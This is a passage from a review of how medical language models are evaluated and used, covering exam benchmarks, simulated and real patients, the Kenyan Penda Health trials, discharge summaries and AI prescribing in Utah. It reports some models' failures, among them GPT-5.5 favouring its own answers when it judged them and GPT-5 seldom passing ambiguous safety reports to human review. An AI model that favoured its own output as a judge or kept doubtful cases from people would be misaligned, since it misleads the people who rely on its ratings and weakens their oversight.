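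The expert system INTERNIST-I needed a hand-written profile for each disease, and MYCIN's builders had to replace its rules to move to a new field. A language model instead learns from a huge body of text, and the same model can then discuss a rash, a drug dose or a rare inherited disorder. This removes the limit that kept more than half of the candidate cases out of INTERNIST-I's test. But the Pittsburgh team could check in advance whether a disease was on the program's list. Users of a language model have no such list to warn them of a gap, and the model will usually answer anyway.

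Researchers disagree about how far success on one task predicts success on another. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) divide clinical competence along eight dimensions, including condition, care setting, task and provider's role, which gives billions of combinations. They argue that validating a model in one combination provides minimal evidence of its competence in another. That seems too strong when the disease changes, since a model that has solved hundreds of unrelated cases will probably do well on the next one. It is more plausible when the setting or role changes. In *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that models which classify images often do much worse on images from outside sources, and they expect coordinated specialist systems to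 work better than one model for everything.

### Examination questions

A MedQA question describes a patient in a paragraph, asks for, say, the diagnosis or the best next step, and lists possible answers. The model picks one, and a computer checks it against the key. Marking requires no human judgement, so other researchers can easily repeat the test. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe current models' scores on licensing examinations as nearly perfect, which means that these examinations can no longer distinguish between the best models. The questions also leave out most of the work of gathering information, because somebody has already chosen the relevant facts and listed the right answer among the options.

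Multiple-choice tests can also make a model look worse than it is. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the study had made the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and had told it not to ask questions. They gave each of five newer models an asthma emergency 25 times with lettered options and 25 times without them. GPT-5.2 was right four times and Gemini 3.1 Pro was never right when they had to choose a letter, but both recommended emergency care all 25 times when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

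This shows that the format can cause failures, but not that it caused ChatGPT Health's, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to that product. The pattern changed when they used the original study's exact prompts. GPT-5.2 was right on all 16 versions of the asthma case, and Claude Opus 4.6 on seven. Across 17 scenarios written by language models, the five models chose the right level of urgency 64% of the time under examination conditions and 70% of the time when replying to messages written like a patient's.

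### The same journal cases in 1982 and 2025

Published hard cases are a more demanding test than examination questions because the model has to produce the diagnosis itself. The best-known source is still the *New England Journal of Medicine* series that the Pittsburgh team used in 1982. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) turned 7,102 cases from the series, dating back to 1923, into a set of tests. They also built CaBot, which writes case discussions in the style of the journal's experts. An earlier version of their paper, *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, gave diagnostic scores for OpenAI's o3, the model CaBot uses.

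| | INTERNIST-I, 1982 | o3 and CaBot, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 19, from 1969 | 377, from 2015 to early 2025 |
| Cases left out | 23 of 42, because the program lacked a profile for a major diagnosis | 32 of 409, because they had no section weighing possible diagnoses |
| Information given | The discussant's findings, entered in the program's own vocabulary | The case as the journal printed it |
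| Looking things up | Only the program's own disease profiles | None for o3; up to 25 searches of 1.6 million abstracts for CaBot |
| Marking | By the program's builders | By another model, which agreed with doctors' marking 86% of the time |
| Score | 25 of 43 diagnoses (58%) | o3 put the final diagnosis first in 60% of cases and in its top ten in 84% |
| Against the journal's experts | 58% to their 81% | Doctors rated CaBot's discussions higher |

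The scores of 58% and 60% measure very different things. INTERNIST-I's score covers only diseases on its list, and its accuracy over the whole field might have been a little above 40%. A language model can take nearly any case in the series as printed, and CaBot can produce a referenced argument for its answer. Capability has therefore improved greatly. INTERNIST-I was well behind the experts on a favourable selection of cases, while language models are roughly level with them, or ahead, on almost all recent ones. Models have also improved since o3. *AI Consilium* (2026) compared eight systems on second opinions for cases from the same journal, and GPT-5.6-Sol came first on every measure.

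Five doctors compared CaBot's discussions with the published ones without knowing which was which. They identified the author correctly in 16 of 62 attempts. Guessing would have given about 31, so they probably noticed a difference and took the better writing for the human's. They also scored CaBot higher on diagnosis, justification, citations and how engaging it was. Its developers had told it to imitate the experts' style, which may have made it more engaging.

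Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 of the journal's cases into exercises in which a model or doctor starts with a short summary and has to request each further fact or test. Microsoft's orchestrator, which has a language model play several roles that debate what to do next, reached 85.5% accuracy in its most accurate setting. Twenty-one doctors averaged about 20%, but they were generalists, and the journal had picked the cases for their difficulty. Unlike the journal's discussants, who can prepare and consult the literature, these doctors worked without search engines, reference works or colleagues. The 85.5% is strong evidence that the system can work through a case, but the "four times" comparison is little guide to how it would compare with doctors in an ordinary hospital, who look things up and refer patients to specialists.

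The published cases and their answers may also have been in the models' training data. Buckley and colleagues checked this and found that the models performed similarly on older cases and on cases published after their training data ended. They also kept each case's abstract out of CaBot's searches.

They then tested CaBot, now running on the newer GPT-5.4, on unpublished referral letters for 72 patients whom earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose. It named the specific diagnosis or gene for 46 of them. But for most of these patients, the answer counted as correct was a specialist centre's leading hypothesis, and some letters already mentioned it. In 26 cases where the letter did not, CaBot named the answer in eight, which is still useful for patients this hard to diagnose.

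A published case also includes the results of much work that doctors have already done. When Buckley and colleagues revealed the journal's cases in stages, o3's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 27% of cases after the first stage and about 55% after the fifth. A doctor seeing a new patient has only the first stage's information and must decide how to get the rest.

### Conversations, and who marks them

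HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how models reply to people. It has 5,000 conversations, most of them written for the test. For each conversation, doctors from a group of 262 wrote criteria for a good reply, such as telling the user to call an ambulance. The model under test writes the next message, a second model decides which criteria it meets, and the score is the share of available points. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at launch, with 60%, and later models have passed it. HealthBench scores only the reply, so it doesn't measure whether the user would understand or follow the advice.

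A language model can mark such tests cheaply, and OpenAI found that its marker agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. But model ratings don't match human ratings in every use. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate tools that advise patients how urgently they need care. Its ratings of how well the tools communicated were almost unrelated to laypeople's ratings (average correlations of about 0.1). Laypeople are not reliable markers of medical quality either. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences between models' answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all the models about equally well.

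In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked at work on OpenEvidence, a search and answer service for clinicians. They had 149 doctors in the relevant specialties compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced them. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. When GPT-5.5 made the same comparisons, it favoured its own answers, and its rankings tended to run opposite to the doctors'.

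OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed it. Doctors chose the answer that seemed more accurate to them, without an independent answer key. They chose each system's answer more often when it was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter one.

A comparison at NYU Langone Health found the opposite, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Feng and colleagues discuss what is apparently the same study. In it, 12 doctors from one institution marked the answers, and the questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT. Each study therefore favoured the kind of tool its questions came from. Both results could be right if doctors bring different questions to different tools, so a hospital would do best to collect questions from its own staff.

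### Simulated patients

A test with actors playing patients can show whether a system asks the right questions. Google's video version of AMIE divides the work among three programs. One talks to the patient and processes only the last five seconds of video so that it can reply in about three seconds. Another tracks possible diagnoses and plans what to ask next. The third detects signs of illness in the video and audio and records them, so that the system can still take account of a cough from the start of the call at the end.

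Nagda and colleagues had 15 professional actors act out 100 scenarios with AMIE by video, with AMIE by text, and with one of ten primary care doctors by video. Twenty other doctors graded the recordings, partly using a 20-point checklist written for each scenario.

| | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist score | 83% | 68% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 98% | 90% |
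| Taking the patient's history | 86% | 78% |
| Guiding the patient through a physical examination | 72% | 39% |

All of these differences, except in the top three diagnoses, are too large to put down to chance. The widest gap was in guiding an examination, for instance by asking the patient to move a painful joint. Doctors seldom do this over video, and it is unclear how much it would help. AMIE diagnosed about as well by text, where it could not see the patient, so the examination probably added little to diagnosis in these scenarios.

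"Expert-level" fairly describes this result if the experts are primary care doctors, here with an average of 4.5 years' experience, and the patients are actors. The scenarios left out children, inpatients, skin disease and any other signs that actors can't fake. The doctors had to turn their cameras off because AMIE has no face, which may have made it harder for them to build rapport. The markers could hear AMIE's synthetic voice, so they knew which consultations were AMIE's. In separate automated tests, AMIE scored 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid eye movement that can indicate brain disease.

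Models have performed less well in psychiatric interviews. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 14 medical trainees and eight experts in simulated encounters. On objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points above the best model built for medicine, and the experts 37 points above it. The best models expressed more empathy than the experts and chose treatments that markers rated more highly, but they were worse at conducting the interview.

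### Doctors with and without GPT-4

None of these tests measured what happens when someone else uses the model's answer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. The trial used six of the 105 cases that Berner and colleagues had collected to test QMR and its competitors. Nobody had published those cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers. The doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final choice and the next steps. Markers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the whole answer.

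The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was too small to rule out a gain of up to eight percentage points for doctors using GPT-4, but a gain that large would still have left them well below GPT-4 alone.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors did not know how to prompt GPT-4. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while 29 of the 50 doctors used the chatbot less than once a month or had never tried it. Doctors may also have stuck to their first idea and dismissed good suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

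A follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how doctors and the model worked together. Seventy clinicians used a version of GPT-4 that gave its own assessment and then listed where the two assessments agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85% when the model gave its assessment first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary references. The model alone scored 90%. Much of the gap in the first trial therefore seems to have come from the way doctors used the chatbot, which a better design can change. The task also matters: in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat and follow up five patients, and those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without.

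Doctors who rely more on a model will also follow more of its mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found both greater accuracy and false reliance among 46 doctors. Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1999 with QMR and Iliad, which led users to correct some wrong diagnoses and abandon some correct ones. A better model raises the share of corrections, but its rarer mistakes may be harder to notice.

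### Members of the public

Bean and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,298 adults in Britain who had no medical role. They gave participants short descriptions of an illness, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

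| | A relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 95% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a person | 66–73% |
| Person's final answer after using the model | Under 35% |

People without a language model had about 1.8 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. Both groups correctly identified what care to seek about 43% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56%.

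The table shows two separate losses. One, of about 26 percentage points, occurred because the models often did not get the facts they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 people had left important information out of their first message, and only seven of those mentioned more symptoms later. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that doctors draw out such information when they take a history, and that tests which supply a tidy description have already done this work for the model.

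At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A model that takes a better history would reduce the first loss. Reducing the second would require the model to give a clear recommendation, which is risky when the model is wrong.

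Tests without human participants did not predict these results. On some topics, models scored above 80% on MedQA questions while the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or less. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. Researchers do not seem to have repeated the experiment with newer models and members of the public, so nobody knows how much of the gap remains. Newer models give better answers when researchers write the questions, but those answers are still not always safe. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose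 large language models*, GPT-5.5 was the best of three models at answering patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency and made major safety errors.

### Accuracy and dangerous mistakes

An accuracy score counts every mistake equally, even though only some would harm a patient. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist label each wrong option in 200 written radiology questions by whether acting on it could cause serious harm. They tested 34 downloadable models under conditions meant to imitate different product setups. In the table, an answer is "dangerously overconfident" if it is wrong, could cause serious harm, and is nearly always the same when researchers repeat the question.

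| Information given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from one search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's summary of the relevant facts | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search made the models more accurate than the single search did, but high-risk errors and overconfidence both rose. A hospital choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked the riskier one. Still, the word "diverge" in the title overstates the general pattern. High-risk errors made up between 40% and 47% of all errors in every row, so most of the improvement in safety came from making fewer errors overall. No product could match the clinician's summary, because its writer knew the right answer.

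The models tended to make dangerous mistakes on the same questions. On the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models gave a high-risk answer when given only the question. Taking a vote among several models therefore gives little protection.

An accurate model can also fail to pass doubtful cases to a person. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models sort hospital reports of safety incidents, some of which are too ambiguous to settle without human review. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 classified the reports about equally well, but GPT-5.5 flagged about 80% of the ambiguous ones for human review, while GPT-5 flagged only 13%.

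## Language models in clinics: what trials and routine use have shown

Few studies have tested language models in the care of real patients, and even fewer have been randomised trials. The fullest evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where researchers studied the same tool twice in 2025. The first study found that clinicians made fewer errors with the tool. The second, a randomised trial that also followed the patients, found no clear benefit to them.

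### A tool that checks clinicians' decisions

Clinical officers, who study for three years and then work for a year under supervision, provide most primary care in Kenya. They see patients of every age with every kind of complaint, often with no specialist to ask, so a tool for them has to cover a wide range of problems.

Penda had already tried two other kinds of software. In 2019 and 2020 it introduced reminders based on fixed rules. Together with other work to improve quality, they raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the reminders covered only some common conditions. In 2024 Penda added a button that sent the patient's record to a language model for comments. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice.

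The 2025 version, AI Consult, automatically sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever an officer finishes part of it, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means that the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it. Unlike INTERNIST-I and QMR, AI Consult can help clinicians who do not realise they need help.

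*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. The table gives the results from March onward, after officers had spent a month getting used to it.

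| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history and examining the patient | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%.

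The raters judged each visit from its written record. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. Some apparent errors may therefore have been things that officers did but did not write down, especially in history-taking, where the improvement was largest. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

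The tool had little effect until Penda worked on getting officers to use it. In the first month, officers who saw red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as officers whose alerts the software recorded but hid. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed an enthusiast at each clinic to coach the others, and told officers how they ranked against their peers. After that, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% afterwards. Much of the benefit of de Dombal's abdominal pain program had also come from the forms and feedback that accompanied it.

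When Penda phoned patients about a week after their visits, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' reports can also be misleading. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs, in the raters' opinion, were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

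In each group, one patient died after a visit in which the model had issued red alerts. In the group without the tool, the patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the officer could not see the alerts. In the group with the tool, the patient was an infant, and the alerts recommended oxygen. That visit took place early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

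### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began a trial at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. *Treatment failure* meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Kenyan family doctors who did not know which officers had the tool decided which events counted as failures.

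Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The family doctors also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they approved of the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the note were each about 70% higher for visits with the tool. The tool made no clear difference to how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure.

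After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were about 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw figures, by contrast, were slightly worse with the tool.

The most likely reason is that the two groups saw their patients at different clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients, and with only about six officers per clinic, chance could easily put most of a clinic's officers in one group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool but only 9% of those seen without it. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. If treatment fails more often at clinics where more officers had the tool, the raw comparison blames the tool for the clinic. An invented example shows how this can reverse a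 result:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 35 of 2,000 (1.75%) | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) |

Patients do better with the tool at both clinics, but the total looks worse because more of the tool's patients came from clinic A.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model, and with about 100 failures in each group, a few events at one large clinic can change it noticeably. The group with the tool also lost more patients to follow-up (61 compared with 29). The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are weaker support than 14 independent estimates would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

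News coverage can easily blur the difference between adjusted odds and actual counts. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The decrease was in the adjusted odds of failure, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

### What a trial of this size could detect

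Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the usual formula is

patients per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

This gives about 2,300 patients per group to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The team raised the number by half to allow for similarities between patients of the same officer, then allowed for losing 10% of patients. That makes about 7,700 in total, and they aimed for 9,000. With the same allowances, detecting a relative fall of 23%, from 2% to 1.54%, would take about 43,000 patients.

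Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the other. The team considered extending the trial to study these events but decided against it after simulations suggested that it would need more than 100,000 patients.

The trial therefore makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. The estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Thirteen fewer would be an important benefit for clinics that see a thousand patients a day.

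### Why better decisions made little visible difference

Raters in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while treatment failed in about one in 50 patients in the trial. The two measures differ, but the gap suggests that most of the errors raters found don't cause trouble within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have conditions that get better by themselves, so even a real improvement in reasoning may change few outcomes.

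Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, she would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home. He might have recovered from the cold within 14 days, and his treatment would have counted as a success in the trial.

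Officers also ignored much of the advice. The family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

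Some of this may reflect the difference between a panel reading notes and an officer with a queue of patients. Officers in the first study complained that the tool recommended drugs they could not get and kept changing its advice. But that study also found that coaching led officers to resolve more alerts. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured the tool's effect when officers were free to ignore it, as they would be in many clinics. A trial with the earlier coaching might have found a larger effect.

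The comparison group may also have been unusually good, because many of its officers had probably used the 2024 version of the tool and some had probably used AI Consult during the first study. Korom and colleagues found that officers learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45 to 50% among the others. If officers retained what they learned, the gap between the groups in the trial would have been smaller.

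### Notes and discharge summaries

Much of the live use of language models is in paperwork, where a clinician can correct a draft before it affects anyone. Agweyu and colleagues cite a small randomised trial in Japan in which a model drafted consultation notes and clinicians checked them. The notes were better in every respect the researchers measured, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. As in Kenya, these were measures of process rather than of patient outcomes.

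Hospitals have tested drafts of discharge summaries more widely. These summaries tell a patient's usual doctor what happened in hospital and what needs to happen next, and a mistake can mean a missed test or the wrong drug. Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues (2026) studied 1,294 London hospital stays in *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*. GPT-4o mini wrote about half of the summaries from the records, and clinicians had written the rest. Twelve doctors judged them without knowing which were which. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, the doctors would have signed 92% of the model's summaries with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. Goldsmith and colleagues report that the doctors gave 26% of the model's summaries and 45% of the clinicians' a score of 3 or more for potential harm from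 missing or incorrect information.

The study compared a model with clinicians on stored cases. The patients had gone home in 2022 and 2023, and no model-written summary reached their doctors, so headlines were wrong to call it a trial. The study is strong evidence that a cheap model can write acceptable drafts, but it doesn't show whether a busy doctor would catch the mistakes in them.

In the Dutch study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries from one hospital without knowing who or what had written each. The model's versions were shorter and about as accurate, but less complete. Both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 85% of cases when the model had written it, compared with 96% when a doctor had. The model may have compared less well than in London partly because the London doctors' summaries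 left much more room for improvement. Reviewers there were ready to sign only 70% of their colleagues' summaries, though the two studies asked different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. A hospital thinking of buying such a tool should first find out how good its own summaries are.

Two small pilots gave drafts to doctors who were treating the patients. *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries* (Grolleau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-week pilot with 11 physicians at a Stanford hospital unit. Software running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed them draft summaries overnight, which they could use, edit or ignore. The physicians reported few errors, but any they overlooked would be missing from the count. They also reported significantly less burnout, though Grolleau and colleagues warn that this relief could disappear if hospitals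 respond by giving doctors more patients. Stanford University (2026) adds that the physicians saved less time than they thought.

The other pilot, at NYU Langone in New York, covered 100 admissions and had senior physicians check the summaries after junior doctors had edited them. The junior doctors changed less in the model's drafts than in those written by physicians, but the senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the model's, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A fluent draft may make people less inclined to check it. Judged only by editing time or the number of changes, the pilot would have looked like a success.

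### Assistants across a whole hospital

The Brussels hospital that had tried an assistant with 28 physicians later offered it to all its staff. Griot and colleagues report that 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. That is about three per person per month, though more than half of the clinicians used it at least once a week. They still used it mainly to find information and help with documents. This is good evidence that clinicians will keep using an assistant built into the records system, whereas few kept using the diagnostic programs of the 1980s.

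Staff gave less feedback than during the pilot. Griot and colleagues conclude that people stop reporting problems once a tool becomes routine, so hospitals also need automatic checks. A fall in complaints is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is making fewer mistakes.

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) carried out such a check on an Epic tool that summarises patients' records, at a system of seven hospitals. Their program split each summary into single statements and searched the record for support for each one. It flagged 11.8% of 40,452 statements from 671 summaries as invented, or about seven per summary. The program makes mistakes. Its results had matched physicians' judgements on 97% of 295 statements, but these came from only five summaries, so the true rate of invented statements could be somewhat higher or lower.

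On average, the Epic tool drew on 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Leaving out most of a long record may be sensible, because much of it is repetitive or no longer matters, but a reader can't tell from the summary whether an important note is missing. When the team regenerated summaries, the two versions had the same meaning in only 38% of 385 pairs. Nearly all clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, while 46% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. Given the number of invented statements, the more cautious clinicians were probably right. The study measured errors in the summaries but did not establish whether any changed a patient's treatment.

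### AMIE with real patients

Google's AMIE, which had done well with actors, has also interviewed real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 adults with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston for *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received a transcript and a summary.

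A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if a patient seemed at risk, but never had to. The true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, because an event that does not occur in *n* patients can have a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. The absence of stops also doesn't mean that AMIE made no mistakes, since the physician talked to each patient afterwards and corrected any. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and anyone who could not use a computer or tablet.

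Eight weeks later, researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and in the top three in 75%. The video version of AMIE did much better in the later test with actors. The versions and cases differed, but real patients also don't have scripted illnesses, and some never receive a firm diagnosis.

Evaluators who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patients, while AMIE could only ask questions. But they could also read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses, which may have made the two sets of diagnoses more alike.

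The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a clinician without talking to AMIE first. It shows that the arrangement is workable under close supervision and that patients liked it, but it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care or would be safe without the supervising physician.

### What the models' plans would cost

AMIE's weakness on cost also appears in a larger case test. In Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), researchers gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 past visits to American clinics and emergency departments. Each system wrote a plan, and the researchers priced its tests and referrals at Medicare rates. The systems' plans averaged $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans. The physicians had ordered no tests in two thirds of the visits, and in those visits every system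 recommended some. Telling the systems to consider cost narrowed the gap but did not close it, and systems built for medicine did no better than general ones.

No patient received any of these plans. The prices also don't show how many of the extra tests would have found something important, or how many patients would have come back for tests their physicians had postponed. A physician may wait because the patient looks well and can return next week, and notes often leave out such reasons.

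In Kenya, where officers made the final decisions, the tool did not raise spending on drugs. Antibiotic costs were about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, and the model cost 4 cents per patient. These figures exclude tests, referrals, and the cost of building the tool and training staff. Still, they suggest that a model's tendency to recommend more care matters less when it comments on a clinician's plan than when it writes the plan.

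### Prescribing without a doctor's visit

Utah has gone further by letting AI programs prescribe. The state already allowed one company's program to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026, it began a pilot in which another company's program, from Nolla Health, issues new acne prescriptions, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review.

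Renewing a prescription is easier in one respect, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The program mainly has to detect reasons to stop or change it, such as a new side effect. The acne program has to make the diagnosis itself, but it can select only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a wrong choice. Both programs take over a clinician's role for a narrow set of problems.

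Oversight of the acne program loosens in stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
- From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

The early stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if they found none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. The weekly samples would also find rare errors slowly. If one prescription in 200 were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the physician would find a wrong one about every ten weeks, provided the error was recognisable from the record. An unsuitable cream is easier to spot there than a question that the program failed to ask. Following up patients whose skin did not improve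 would help find such omissions.

### Which tasks have evidence of benefit

The table places these uses on the ladder of evidence.

| Task | Strongest evidence described here | Quality of the work | Results for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a clinician's decisions | Large randomised trial with patient outcomes | Better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans | No significant difference in 14 days |
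| Drafting consultation notes | Small randomised trial with process measures | Better notes | Not measured |
| Drafting discharge summaries | Small pilots in live use | Few reported errors in one, more errors than physicians in another | Not measured |
| Finding and summarising information in records | Routine use | Regular use, but many invented statements in one tool | Not measured |
| Interviewing patients before a visit | Supervised study without a comparison group | Diagnoses about as good as clinicians' | No comparison possible |
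| Writing a care plan alone | Comparison with clinicians on stored cases | Plans three times as expensive | Not measured |
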